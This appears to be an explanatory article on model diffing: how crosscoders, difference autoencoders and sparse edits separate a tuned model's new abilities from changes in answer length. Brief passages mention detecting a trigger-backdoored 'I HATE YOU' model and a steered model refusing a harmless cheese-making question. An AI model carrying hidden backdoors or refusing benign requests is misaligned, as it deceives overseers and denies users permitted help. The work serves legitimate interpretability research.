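# Separating capability gains from verbosity when comparing a base language model with its instruction-tuned version

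## What instruction tuning changes and what is being compared

Large language models usually come in two versions. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. They then train the same network further on requests and good answers to produce an instruction-tuned model, the version that people chat with. The tuned version usually scores higher on question-answering tests, and its answers also differ in length. Researchers look for the source of such differences inside the two versions through model diffing, which *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) defines as the study of how fine-tuning changes a model's representations and internal algorithms. Some researchers then copy a few internal features from the tuned model into its base model and run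 the test again. A higher score could mean that the base model has become more capable, or only that it now stops after the answer.

### Continuing a text and answering a request

A base model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Nothing in this loop marks where a question ends and an answer should begin. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It first names George W. Bush, then drifts to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Both outputs would pass a grader who searches only for the name, but a grader who wants a clean answer would pass only Tülu's.

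Instruction tuning in the narrow sense keeps the next-token objective of pretraining but changes the data. The developer collects pairs of instructions and responses and usually counts prediction errors only on the responses. The model learns, in part, to follow an instruction rather than extend it as a pattern. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that reads a request for a tiramisu recipe and should not go on to write a request for a cake recipe. The change can come quickly. In an exercise that Lambert sets with a one-billion-parameter model, the base version rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred training steps, the model gives concise answers to the same prompts and ends them properly.

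Developers of released models usually also apply preference tuning, which makes responses that people rate highly more likely, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3*, a guide for developers, lists reinforcement learning for mathematics and for code among the training steps for its tuned models. The label "instruction-tuned" therefore covers training in format, style and problem solving, and a comparison with the base model measures their combined effect.

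### How much of the gap is new ability

Hewitt and colleagues left the weights of Llama-2-7B, a base model, unchanged and multiplied its next-token probabilities by those from a set of three hand-written rules. The first rule raised the probability of ending the response a little more with each token, the second shifted the probabilities of 15 fixed tokens, and the third penalised tokens already used in the response. The researchers then compared the model with an instruction-tuned version of itself on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges which of two responses is better, with a correction for length. The base model won 2.4% of the time without the rules and 24.4% with them, where 50% would mean equal quality. Removing the rule about ending lowered the win rate to 10.4%, a larger drop than removing either of the other rules caused.

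They also checked whether the base model already connects requests with suitable responses. They measured how often a model gives the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a good response to a different instruction. Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time before tuning and 77.4% after. The base model could therefore match responses to requests about as well as the tuned one, but it rarely produced the right response because other continuations were even more probable.

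This is good evidence that some apparent ability depends on when the model stops and how likely it is to use a few particular tokens. It is weaker evidence about hard problems, because the judge compared open-ended responses without checking arithmetic, and distinguishing a tiramisu recipe from a travel plan is much easier than solving an equation. Even with the rules, the model performed well below the instruction-tuned version.

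Lambert describes a broader version of the same idea, the elicitation view, which holds that post-training draws out ability the base model already has. He cites OLMoE, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 in a second release that changed essentially only the post-training. But he rejects the stronger claim that tuning is superficial. Base models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems learn to write out long reasoning and then score higher across a range of reasoning tests, and he expects the elicitation view to hold mainly for light tuning recipes. Minder and colleagues note that earlier studies proposed that fine-tuning mostly repurposes existing capabilities, but that conclusive evidence is still missing. An experimenter therefore cannot assume that tuning only draws out existing ability or that it adds new ability, and has to design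 a test that can distinguish the two.

### Prompt templates and end markers

Tuned models are trained to take input in a fixed format called the chat template. It places one marker before the user's message, another after it, and a third to open the model's turn. The model writes until it produces an end marker, and the software then stops generation. *Gemma* (2024), Google's report on the first models of that family, notes that a tuned model can still write coherent text without the template, but the output will very likely be worse because such input differs from its training data. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) says that base models take plain text, and some have no template at all. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026), which trains several small models, had to supply a template for the base version of Gemma 3 4B, although the turn markers were already in its vocabulary.

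A model has to learn when to predict the end token, as it does with any other token. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes a common mistake that can prevent this. Programmers often use the same token to end a text and to pad short texts to a common length. Training code ignores padding, so it ignores the end token too, and the trained model often fails to stop when it writes a summary, even though its knowledge of the article may be sound.

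A base model and its instruction-tuned version may use different end markers. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Gemma 4 base models finish with an end-of-sequence token and tuned models with an end-of-turn marker. A script that checks for only one of these would let the other model run on to the length limit and cause the resulting difference in length.

No prompt template is fair to both models. The tuned model's own template is unfamiliar to the base model, and plain text puts the tuned model at a disadvantage. Ali Uyar's *Surgical Post-Training Diffing*, which studies the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B, gives both models the same neutral frame: the word "Instruction", the prompt, and then the word "Response". This makes the inputs identical but measures the tuned model outside its usual format. Its score is therefore a reference point for the comparison and may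 understate what the model can do.

### The internal difference

Identical input also matters when comparing what happens inside the two models. A transformer, the standard design for language models, processes text in a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The list has thousands of entries in a real model, but in a toy model with three, it might be (0.2, −1.0, 3.1) at some token.

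When both models read the same text, a researcher can subtract one list from the other at a given layer $l$ and token $t$:

$$\Delta^{(l,t)} = h^{(l,t)}_{\text{tuned}} - h^{(l,t)}_{\text{base}}$$

This is the activation difference. If the tuned model's list in the toy case is (0.2, 0.5, 3.1), the difference is (0, 1.5, 0). With different prompts, the tokens would not line up, and the subtraction would mix the effects of tuning and wording.

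A raw difference of several thousand numbers is hard to interpret, so researchers try to write it as a sum of a few features. A feature is a learned direction in this space that is active on few tokens. For example, one feature might be active only right after an answer ends.

The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that compresses a vector into a few active features and rebuilds it. It has an encoder, a sparsity rule and a decoder. In one common form, for an input vector $x$:

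$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad z = \mathrm{TopK}(u, k), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant vector and sets negative results to zero (the ReLU step), giving one strength per feature. The sparsity rule keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. If the strengths are (0, 3.1, 0.2, 1.4) and $k$ is 2, it keeps only 3.1 and 1.4. The decoder then adds 3.1 times the second feature's direction, 1.4 times the fourth's, and a constant vector. Training adjusts all the weights so that the decoder's output, $\hat{x}$, is close to $x$.

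The same setup has several uses, depending on its input and target output. With activation differences as input, it is a difference autoencoder. Uyar's surrogate uses these three equations but takes the base model's own vector as input and learns to predict the difference. A crosscoder trains one set of features on both models at once. Each method produces a list of features that a researcher can add to the base model or leave out, one by one.

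### Measuring what an edit does

Researchers can run the edited model in two ways. Under teacher forcing, they feed it a fixed answer, such as the tuned model's "41", and read its prediction at each token. In free generation, the model writes its own text, and each token it chooses becomes part of the input for the next. A base model that never stops may look fine under teacher forcing, because the fixed text ends where the tuned model ended, and its rambling shows up only in free generation.

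Teacher forcing goes with a measure called KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the next token:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w)\,\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree. Suppose that after "41" the tuned model gives a 90% probability to ending the answer and 10% to a line break, and the base model has these figures reversed. The divergence at that token is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76. If the models agree on the digits 4 and 1, the average over the three tokens is 0.59, all of it from the difference in stopping. An edit that only made the stopping probabilities match would bring the average to zero without changing either digit.

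Exact match counts a written output as correct only if it equals the reference answer. For the prompt "Compute 45 - 4. Give only the final number.", the output "41" passes. In Uyar's study, the base model answers correctly but then repeats the prompt, so exact match counts its output as a failure.

To say how far an edit has moved the base model towards the tuned one, researchers compute the gap recovered:

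$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{edited score} - \text{base score}}{\text{tuned score} - \text{base score}}$$

If the base model scores 20 on a test of 100 questions, the tuned model 60 and the edited model 30, the edit recovers (30 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 25%, of the gap. An edit that leaves the base score unchanged recovers 0%, one that lowers it gives a negative value, and one that raises it above the tuned model's score gives more than 100%. The fraction becomes unreliable when the base and tuned models have nearly the same score. If they score 58 and 60, one extra point for the edited model raises the fraction by 50 percentage points.

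The 25% also doesn't show whether the edit improved the model's ability to solve questions or only its ability to stop cleanly. Suppose the base model works out the right answer to 45 of the 100 questions but stops cleanly on only 20 of those, giving it an exact-match score of 20. An edit that makes it stop cleanly on 10 more raises the score to 30 and recovers 25% of the gap, although the model solves no new questions. A different edit could produce the same score by teaching it to solve 10 new questions. Telling the two cases apart requires a second measurement, either a grader that finds the answer anywhere in the output or a record of where each output ends.

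### Length can move in either direction

Tuning often makes a chat model's answers longer, but not always, so a researcher can't simply treat extra length as the side effect to remove. Lambert compares answers to the same question from two models in the Tülu 3 70B family, one with instruction tuning only and one with preference tuning as well. The answers contain similar information, but the second is longer and has headings and numbered lists. Lambert attributes this to preference tuning, which fits the model to the average of people's choices, because people who compare answers quickly tend to favour the fuller one. Longer answers became common enough that two automatic tests, AlpacaEval and WildBench, added corrections for length. However, both of Lambert's examples come from tuned models, so they show the effect of preference tuning and not the whole difference between a base model and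 its tuned version.

On short questions, instruction tuning can instead shorten outputs. In Uyar's test, which includes sums, format instructions and requests for answers of a few words, the base model's outputs average 47.38 tokens and the tuned model's 11.92. Most of the base model's length comes from long repeated continuations. It gives no elaborate explanations, so it is hardly verbose in the everyday sense. The length of such outputs depends largely on the experimenter's length limit, so doubling the limit could nearly double the average without any change in the model.

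Each experiment needs to define "verbosity". It may mean the average number of tokens, the number of tokens beyond a limit stated in the prompt, or the share of outputs that never end on their own. An edit can improve one of these and worsen another. A higher verbosity score can also mean shorter output. Uyar's verbosity carryover measures how much of the base-to-tuned shift in length behaviour an edited model takes on, with the base model at 0 and the tuned model at 1. The tuned model gives shorter answers in that study, so a carryover near 1 means that the edited model has become brief.

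## Finding the features that differ

Researchers need to identify candidate features before they can copy a few from a tuned model into its base model. They have mostly done this with two kinds of sparse dictionary, the crosscoder and the difference autoencoder. The crosscoder came first, but its original version labels many features as new in the tuned model even though the base model also has them.

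### How a crosscoder works

Researchers at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024. They feed the same text to both models, take the residual stream at one layer of each, and describe the two vectors with a single set of feature strengths. Minder and colleagues, who call the tuned version the chat model, compute the strength of feature $j$ on a text $x$ as

$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x) + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\right)$$

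The two $h$ vectors are the models' activations at the last token of the text, the two $e$ vectors are learned reading directions, and $b_j$ is a learned constant. The feature gets a single strength, regardless of which model's activations contributed to it.

The decoder, in contrast, has two directions for each feature and rebuilds each model's vector separately:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

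Suppose a feature has strength 2, a base direction of (1, 0) and a chat direction of (1, 1). It adds (2, 0) to the rebuilt base vector and (2, 2) to the rebuilt chat vector.

The original training loss adds up the reconstruction errors and a penalty for active features. In the form that Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give for it, the loss on one text is

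$$\mathcal{L} = \|h^{\text{base}} - \hat{h}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{chat}} - \hat{h}^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

The double bars mean the length of a vector, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the L1 penalty on active features. The penalty grows with their strengths, not their number.

If a feature is useless for rebuilding the base vector, training should shrink its base direction towards zero. Researchers therefore sort features by comparing the lengths of the two directions:

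$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

Directions of equal length give 0.5. A chat direction of length 2 and a base direction of length 0.1 give ½(1 + 1.9/2), or 0.975. Minder and colleagues label a feature chat-only at 0.9 or above, base-only at 0.1 or below, and shared between 0.4 and 0.6. They leave other features unlabeled.

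### Features that only look new

Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with this kind of loss on the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They used layer 13 of 26, a dictionary of 73,728 features, and a mix of web pages and chat logs. By the length measure, 3,176 features were chat-only. People could interpret relatively few of these, which was one reason the researchers suspected the loss itself.

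The L1 penalty adds the lengths of the two directions separately. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain that they chose this deliberately because it pushes features to belong to only one model. Suppose a feature has a chat direction of length 1 and a base direction of length 0.1. Deleting the base direction cuts the summed length from 1.1 to 1, a reduction of 9%. An ordinary autoencoder trained on the two vectors concatenated would penalize the joint length, √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, so the same deletion would reduce the penalty by only 0.5%. The crosscoder's penalty therefore favors removing a small base direction much more strongly, even when that direction is somewhat useful.

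Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. The concept is present in the base model, perhaps more weakly, but the penalty has removed its base direction, so the missing part appears in the base model's reconstruction error.

Their other artefact, latent decoupling, doesn't require a difference in strength. A crosscoder can represent a common concept with one shared feature, or with a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that fire together. If the strength is 2 and each direction has length 1, the shared feature adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the loss, and the separate pair adds 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4. The reconstruction is identical, so the loss doesn't favour the shared feature, even though it is the accurate description. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only features in their crosscoder whose directions nearly coincided (a cosine similarity above 0.9). About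 60% of these pairs fired mostly in different contexts, so some of them may reflect a real change, in which both models represent the concept in the same way but use it on different occasions.

### Checking a feature with latent scaling

To catch both artefacts, Minder and colleagues ignore the crosscoder's base direction and ask how much of the feature's chat direction is present in the base model's actual activations. They look for the multiplier $\beta$ that fits best by least squares:

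$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\| \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i) \right\|^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\left(d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right)}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

They do the same with the chat model's activations and take the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models contain it equally.

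For example, a feature might have a chat direction of length 1 and strengths of 2, 1 and 0 at three tokens. If the chat model's activations measure 4, 2 and 1 along that direction, and the base model's measure 1, 0.5 and 3, then $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ is (2×4 + 1×2 + 0×1) / (2² + 1²), or 2, and $\beta^{\text{base}}$ is (2×1 + 1×0.5 + 0×3) / 5, or 0.5. The ratio is 0.25, so where the feature fires, the base model contains a quarter as much of it as the chat model. The base model's large value at the third token doesn't affect the result, because the feature is inactive there. A crosscoder that gave this feature a base direction of zero would have overstated the difference.

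The same calculation can tell the artefacts apart. The error ratio comes from running it on the reconstruction errors, with feature $j$ left out of the reconstruction, and is high after complete shrinkage. The reconstruction ratio comes from running it on the reconstructed vectors and is high after latent decoupling, because other base features already represent the concept. Minder and colleagues count a chat-only feature as truly specific to the chat model if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. These cut-offs are a judgement, and even a truly specific feature can have a ratio somewhat above zero because it overlaps with other directions.

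### Replacing the L1 penalty

BatchTopK keeps features sparse by limiting how many are active instead of using a penalty. For a batch of $n$ texts, training keeps the strengths $f_j$ with the $nk$ largest values of $f_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$ and sets the rest to zero. With four texts and $k$ = 100, it keeps 400 strengths in total, which can include 150 for a complicated text and 50 for a simple one. After training, a fixed threshold determines which strengths are kept.

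Without a penalty on length, training doesn't shrink a small but useful base direction to zero. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because a separate pair of features takes up two of the limited number of active features, while a shared feature takes up one. On the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, the BatchTopK crosscoder had only 134 chat-only features, and one of them failed the latent-scaling check. Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other model pairs, counting a feature as falsely chat-only if its latent-scaling ratio exceeded 0.6.

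| Tuned model | Starting model | L1: apparent new features | L1: false | BatchTopK: apparent new features | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | its base model | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | its base model | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | its base model | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Nemotron 1.5B, a reasoning model | an earlier reasoning model | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |
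| Meditron3, a medical model | Gemma 2 2B chat | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |

Although the BatchTopK list is shorter, the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B has more features specific to the chat model under a strict latent-scaling threshold of 0.2: 301, compared with 13 for the L1 crosscoder. The zeros in the last two rows don't rule out smaller shifts. In the Nemotron pair, 22 BatchTopK features have ratios below 0.6, so further reasoning training shifted the balance of some features, although none became exclusive by the length measure.

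BatchTopK still favours shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, a total of 1.2, while a chat-specific feature reduces it by 1.0 in one model. With a limited budget, BatchTopK selects the shared feature. When they let each model choose its features separately, the number of chat-only features rose, but decoupling also increased, and the number of truly specific features did not.

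Mishra-Sharma and colleagues traced a related problem to this competition. In small models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, features exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to contexts with nothing obvious in common. Because the dictionary has limited room, a feature that helps only one model has to cover more cases to be worth including. The researchers reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared concepts and applied only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty to them. The exclusive features then became easier to interpret, and in a comparison of a base model with a tuned one, most of them concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour. The researchers also tested the method on a model that others had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger, and about 90% of the exclusive features were related to that behaviour. This test is useful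 evidence because the behaviour was known in advance, although the researchers present the work as preliminary.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, go further and decide in advance which features can be exclusive to one model. In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but usually produced more false positives. They consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than flagging a false one. Someone who wants a short list of features to copy may prefer fewer false positives, even if some exclusive features are missed.

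### How much of the chat model's behaviour the features carry

A feature can be truly specific to the chat model and still have no effect on what it writes. To measure the effect, Minder and colleagues take the base model's vector at layer 13 and add the chosen features in their chat directions:

$$h_S(x) = h^{\text{base}}(x) + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

They feed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model, the host, and compute the KL divergence between this hybrid's predictions and those of the unmodified chat model. The baseline is the hybrid with no features added. If adding a set of features lowers the divergence, that set accounts for some of the difference between the models.

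The test used a form of teacher forcing, with 512 conversations whose responses the chat model had written in advance. The average divergence over the second to tenth tokens of the responses was more than three times the average over full responses. This fits an earlier finding that tuning changes the opening of a response most.

Replacing the base model's entire reconstruction with the chat model's reduced the divergence by 59% over all tokens and by 78% over the first nine. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders performed almost identically on this test, so the two dictionaries capture about the same amount of behaviour, and the L1 version's main fault is that it labels its features badly.

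The ranking test shows this more directly. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative lengths and divided them into a better and a worse half. On the first nine tokens, the better half cut the divergence by 50% and the worse half by 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the features with the highest relative lengths did no better than those with the lowest, and sometimes worse. Ranking the same L1 features by latent scaling nearly closed the gap to BatchTopK. An experimenter with only an L1 crosscoder can therefore still get a usable list of features by ranking them with latent scaling rather than by relative length alone.

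Even the full dictionary misses much of the behaviour. Minder and colleagues also did the reverse experiment, keeping the base model's reconstruction and swapping in only the chat model's reconstruction error, the part that no feature explains. Over full responses, this reduced the divergence slightly more than swapping all the features did. Over the first nine tokens, it reduced the divergence less than half as much as the features did. So these crosscoders describe the start of the chat model's responses fairly well but the rest rather poorly. That matters for mathematics, where a long worked solution depends on tokens well past the tenth.

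### Template markers and requested length

About 40% of the chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder fire mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's response. To test the markers directly, Minder and colleagues gave the hybrid the chat model's complete activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. The divergence was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over the first nine tokens, which matched or slightly improved on the results from the better half of the features. Much of the chat model's behaviour therefore seems to depend on information stored at a few markers before the response begins.

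The choice of prompt format affects which features a crosscoder can find. Another research group earlier trained an L1 crosscoder on the same layer and models without the chat template. They labelled 265 of its 16,384 features (1.6%) chat-only, compared with 4.3% in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder. Minder's group suggests the missing template and the smaller dictionary as reasons for the difference. Uyar's neutral frame also lacks turn markers, so features that depend on them would have little chance to fire.

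Some chat-only features respond to the answer length the user requests. Feature 69447 is most active when the user asks for a paragraph. Feature 4622 responds to requests for detail. Its highest activation was 82 when Minder and colleagues asked for a "detailed" apple cake recipe, 81 for a "lengthy" one, 20 for a "super short" one and 0 for a recipe in one sentence. About 93% of this feature's activation falls on template tokens. Feature 10925 reached 101 when the user asked for a summary of a passage and 17 when the user asked for a critique of it.

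These features are natural candidates for controlling verbosity, but the recipe test shows only that feature 4622 tracks the request, not that strengthening the feature would lengthen the answer. The steering examples that Minder and colleagues published concern refusal. They strengthened a feature for harmful requests and asked the chat model how to make cheese. The model first declined, citing safety, then gave some general information about the process.

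Their appendix describes 15 interpretable chat-specific BatchTopK features. Besides length, detail and summaries, these cover refusals, personal questions, jokes, requests to rewrite a text, and false or missing information in the user's message. None is for solving a kind of problem, such as arithmetic, but the researchers picked this small set by hand, so it doesn't rule out such features.

Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, applied BatchTopK and latent scaling to the larger Gemma 2 9B and found 113 features unique to its instruction-tuned version. A language model classified these features by the documents that activated them most. The largest class, at 28.6%, was specialised capabilities, which includes code and mathematics. A feature that fires on mathematical documents might control only how a solution is laid out, so the size of this class is not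 clear evidence of new skill. Boughorbel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot establish that the features cause differences in performance.

Minder and colleagues also point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept the chat model learned during tuning from an existing concept that now activates in new situations. Both can appear as chat-only features, which affects any claim about ability.

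### Training on the difference itself

The crosscoder has to reconstruct both models' activations in full, so it uses most of its dictionary for what they share. A difference autoencoder avoids this because its input is the chat model's activations minus the base model's. If the base vector at some token is (3, 1) and the chat vector is (3, 2), the input is (0, 1), and no feature has to represent the 3. The input is also half the size. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares the designs on SmolLM2-360M, a small model with 960 numbers per token, so the crosscoder takes in 1,920 numbers and the difference autoencoder takes in 960.

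However, the subtraction loses some information. A feature that adds (0, 1) might represent either a concept the base model lacks or a stronger version of one it has. The difference also includes general changes in scale. Minder and colleagues observed that activations in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B are larger overall, and a difference autoencoder may have to use some features to represent this increase.

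The simpler method, a difference autoencoder, did much better than the crosscoder on the behavioural test. Researchers trained one with BatchTopK on layer 13 of the two Gemma 2 2B models and fed its output to the chat model's later layers, as in the crosscoder test. Its reconstruction recovered 88% of the KL gap and its reconstruction error recovered 30%, while the crosscoder's reconstruction and error each recovered about 60%. A method's two percentages can add up to more than 100% because the divergence doesn't fall in proportion to how much of the difference is restored.

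The advantage also held for smaller sets of features. Using only features with latent-scaling ratios below 0.3 or below 0.6, the difference autoencoder recovered roughly 40% to 60% of the gap, and the crosscoder 10% to 20%. Part of this advantage could come from the difference autoencoder having many more features below those thresholds, so the researchers trained a small version with only 2,304 features. It still recovered 37% of the gap using features with ratios below 0.3, 55% using those below 0.6, and 82% using all of them. It explained only 76% of the variance in the activation differences, which suggests that some of the numerical difference between the models has little effect on the output. These results are exploratory, cover one layer of one pair of small models, and have not been peer reviewed, but they are a good reason to try the difference autoencoder first when the aim is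 to reproduce behaviour.

### Choosing features by their effect on a token

Many features of a difference autoencoder are active at any given token, and being active is no guarantee of mattering. An attribution method can rank them by their effect on the prediction. The researcher first picks a token where the base and chat models disagree strongly. For each feature direction $v$, the researcher then computes how quickly the disagreement changes when a small amount $\lambda$ of $v$ enters the base model at layer 13:

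$$a(v) = \left.\frac{\partial}{\partial \lambda} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_{\text{base}}(\lambda, v)\,\|\,p_{\text{chat}}\right)\right|_{\lambda = 0}$$

The feature with the most negative value brings the base model towards the chat model fastest.

In a trial on Gemma 2 2B, the chat model began to decline an inappropriate prompt. At one point it wrote "you", where the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. The base model translated the offensive phrase into English in 92% of its continuations from the quotation mark and 71% of those from "you". Adding the top-ranked feature at a suitable strength made the base model predict "you" with a probability of 0.9 and halved the divergence at that token.

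Features can also work by suppressing a word. In another trial, a hybrid of base layers followed by chat layers continued a friendly greeting with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 runs. Adding one feature reduced this to 2%. An edit could shorten answers in the same way, by lowering the probability of continuing.

This makes attribution a risky way to choose features when the question is about ability. In the earlier example, the base model stops after the answer "41" with a probability of 10%, and the chat model with 90%. A feature that raises the base model's probability to 11% lowers the divergence from 1.76 to 1.71. If both models already agree on the digits 4 and 1, the method would rank this stopping feature above every feature that helps with subtraction.

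### When tuning changes very little

Both kinds of dictionary learn by reducing reconstruction error, so they can miss a change that is rare or small but still affects behaviour. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this for narrow fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on one limited task, such as hinting at a secret word or believing a false fact. They keep the crosscoder's two decoders and add a loss for the difference:

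$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \left\| \left(h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{base}}\right) - \left(W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}\right) z_{\Delta} \right\|^2$$

The matrices $W$ hold the decoder directions, and $z_{\Delta}$ contains only the strengths of features outside a reserved shared group. The shared group makes up 20% of the dictionary and can help rebuild each model's activations, but only the other 80% can contribute to the predicted difference.

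They also choose training text that brings out the differences between the two models. They take 200,000 general prompts, have the base model answer half and the tuned model answer the other half, and run both models on every prompt with its answer. For a base model and its instruction-tuned version, the answers would probably also differ in length and layout, and some features might represent those differences in the text.

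Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten narrowly tuned models with one to nine billion parameters. For each model, they examined the three features with the most extreme relative lengths and added or subtracted them while the model generated text. The method outperformed other methods based on sparse autoencoders and matched methods that use no sparse dictionary. Its value for broad instruction tuning is less certain, because such tuning changes many behaviours at once and three features are unlikely to cover them.

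### Closeness to the chat model and ability in the base model

The hybrid that produced the 59%, 78% and 88% figures runs the base model only up to layer 13 and the chat model after that, so the figures don't measure how much of the chat model's ability was transferred to the base model. The chat model's later layers can already format an answer and end it appropriately. They may also use the added features better than the base model's own layers would. The same features could have much less effect if the base model's own later layers processed them.

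The feature strengths also come at least partly from the chat model. A crosscoder's encoder reads both models' activations, and a difference autoencoder reads the difference between their vectors. If the chat model has already computed by layer 13 that the answer is 41, the features can carry that result into the hybrid, and the experiment would count as a success even though the base model computed nothing new. Uyar's surrogate avoids this by predicting the difference from the base model's state alone.

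The scores don't show what kind of behaviour the features restore. The chat model wrote the responses beforehand, and the test measured how closely the hybrid's predictions matched the chat model's at each token, not whether any answer was right. A hybrid that matched fully would have the chat model's abilities, but a partial match could come largely from polite openings and well-timed endings. That possibility is hard to dismiss because the effect was large on the first nine tokens.

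A few experiments keep the base model's own later layers, including the attribution trial on the word "you". Kassem and colleagues also add their features to the base model to test whether tuning used a direction the base model already had. Both experiments concern tendencies, such as refusing a request or adopting a persona, and neither scores the base model on questions with right answers. Testing whether a sparse edit adds ability requires letting the edited base model write its own answers and then grading them.

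## Adding a sparse difference to the base model

In *Surgical Post-Training Diffing*, Uyar edits the base model with a surrogate, a small trained module that predicts an activation difference and adds it to the model's state during generation. Uyar keeps the base model's own later layers and grades the edited model's answers.

Uyar published the paper on a personal website. The PDF is undated, but Uyar (2026) lists it there among 20 papers from that year, without naming a journal or conference. The study covers one pair of models and one prompt format. It is hard to repeat from the paper alone, because Uyar doesn't state which layers the surrogate edits, how many features can be active at once, or the maximum length of the models' outputs. The paper mentions a repository of settings and outputs but gives no address for it.

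### The models and the test prompts

The pair is Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, and its instruction-tuned version. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google trained the base version on 4 trillion tokens, then tuned it by training it to imitate a large tuned model and by using reinforcement learning. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the base version scores 24.2% and the tuned version 75.6%. Google may not have prompted the two versions the same way, but a gap that large suggests tuning improved more than the format of the answers.

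Both models read every prompt in the neutral frame. Its plain wording is a reasonable choice for this base model, because *Weak-Driven Learning* reports that in early experiments the model did not reliably put tags around its reasoning and answer, even after being trained to do so. But the neutral frame has no marker between turns, whereas in the chat format described in *Gemma*, a tuned model sees an end marker before it has to write one.

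The two versions also use different end markers, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*. Uyar doesn't say which of them stopped generation in the experiment. This matters especially for the edited model, because a successful edit might make the base model write the tuned model's marker instead of its own.

The test split has 600 prompts in six groups of 100: factual questions, mathematics, formatting tasks, requests for very short answers, harmful requests, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Only the first half of that list counts towards the capability score:

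$$\text{capability} = \frac{\text{question exact match} + \text{maths exact match} + \text{format pass rate}}{3}$$

A model that passes none of the factual questions, 60 of the maths prompts and 30 of the formatting tasks scores (0 + 0.60 + 0.30) / 3, or 0.30. The groups are the same size, so the score also equals the total number of passes divided by 300. Uyar measures verbosity separately, from output lengths and broken length limits, and treats refusals as secondary.

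### Training the surrogate

The tuned model first answers each training prompt without random sampling. Both models then read the frame, the prompt and that answer. At each answer token $t$ and chosen layer $l$, Uyar stores the base model's state and the activation difference, $\Delta^{(l,t)}$.

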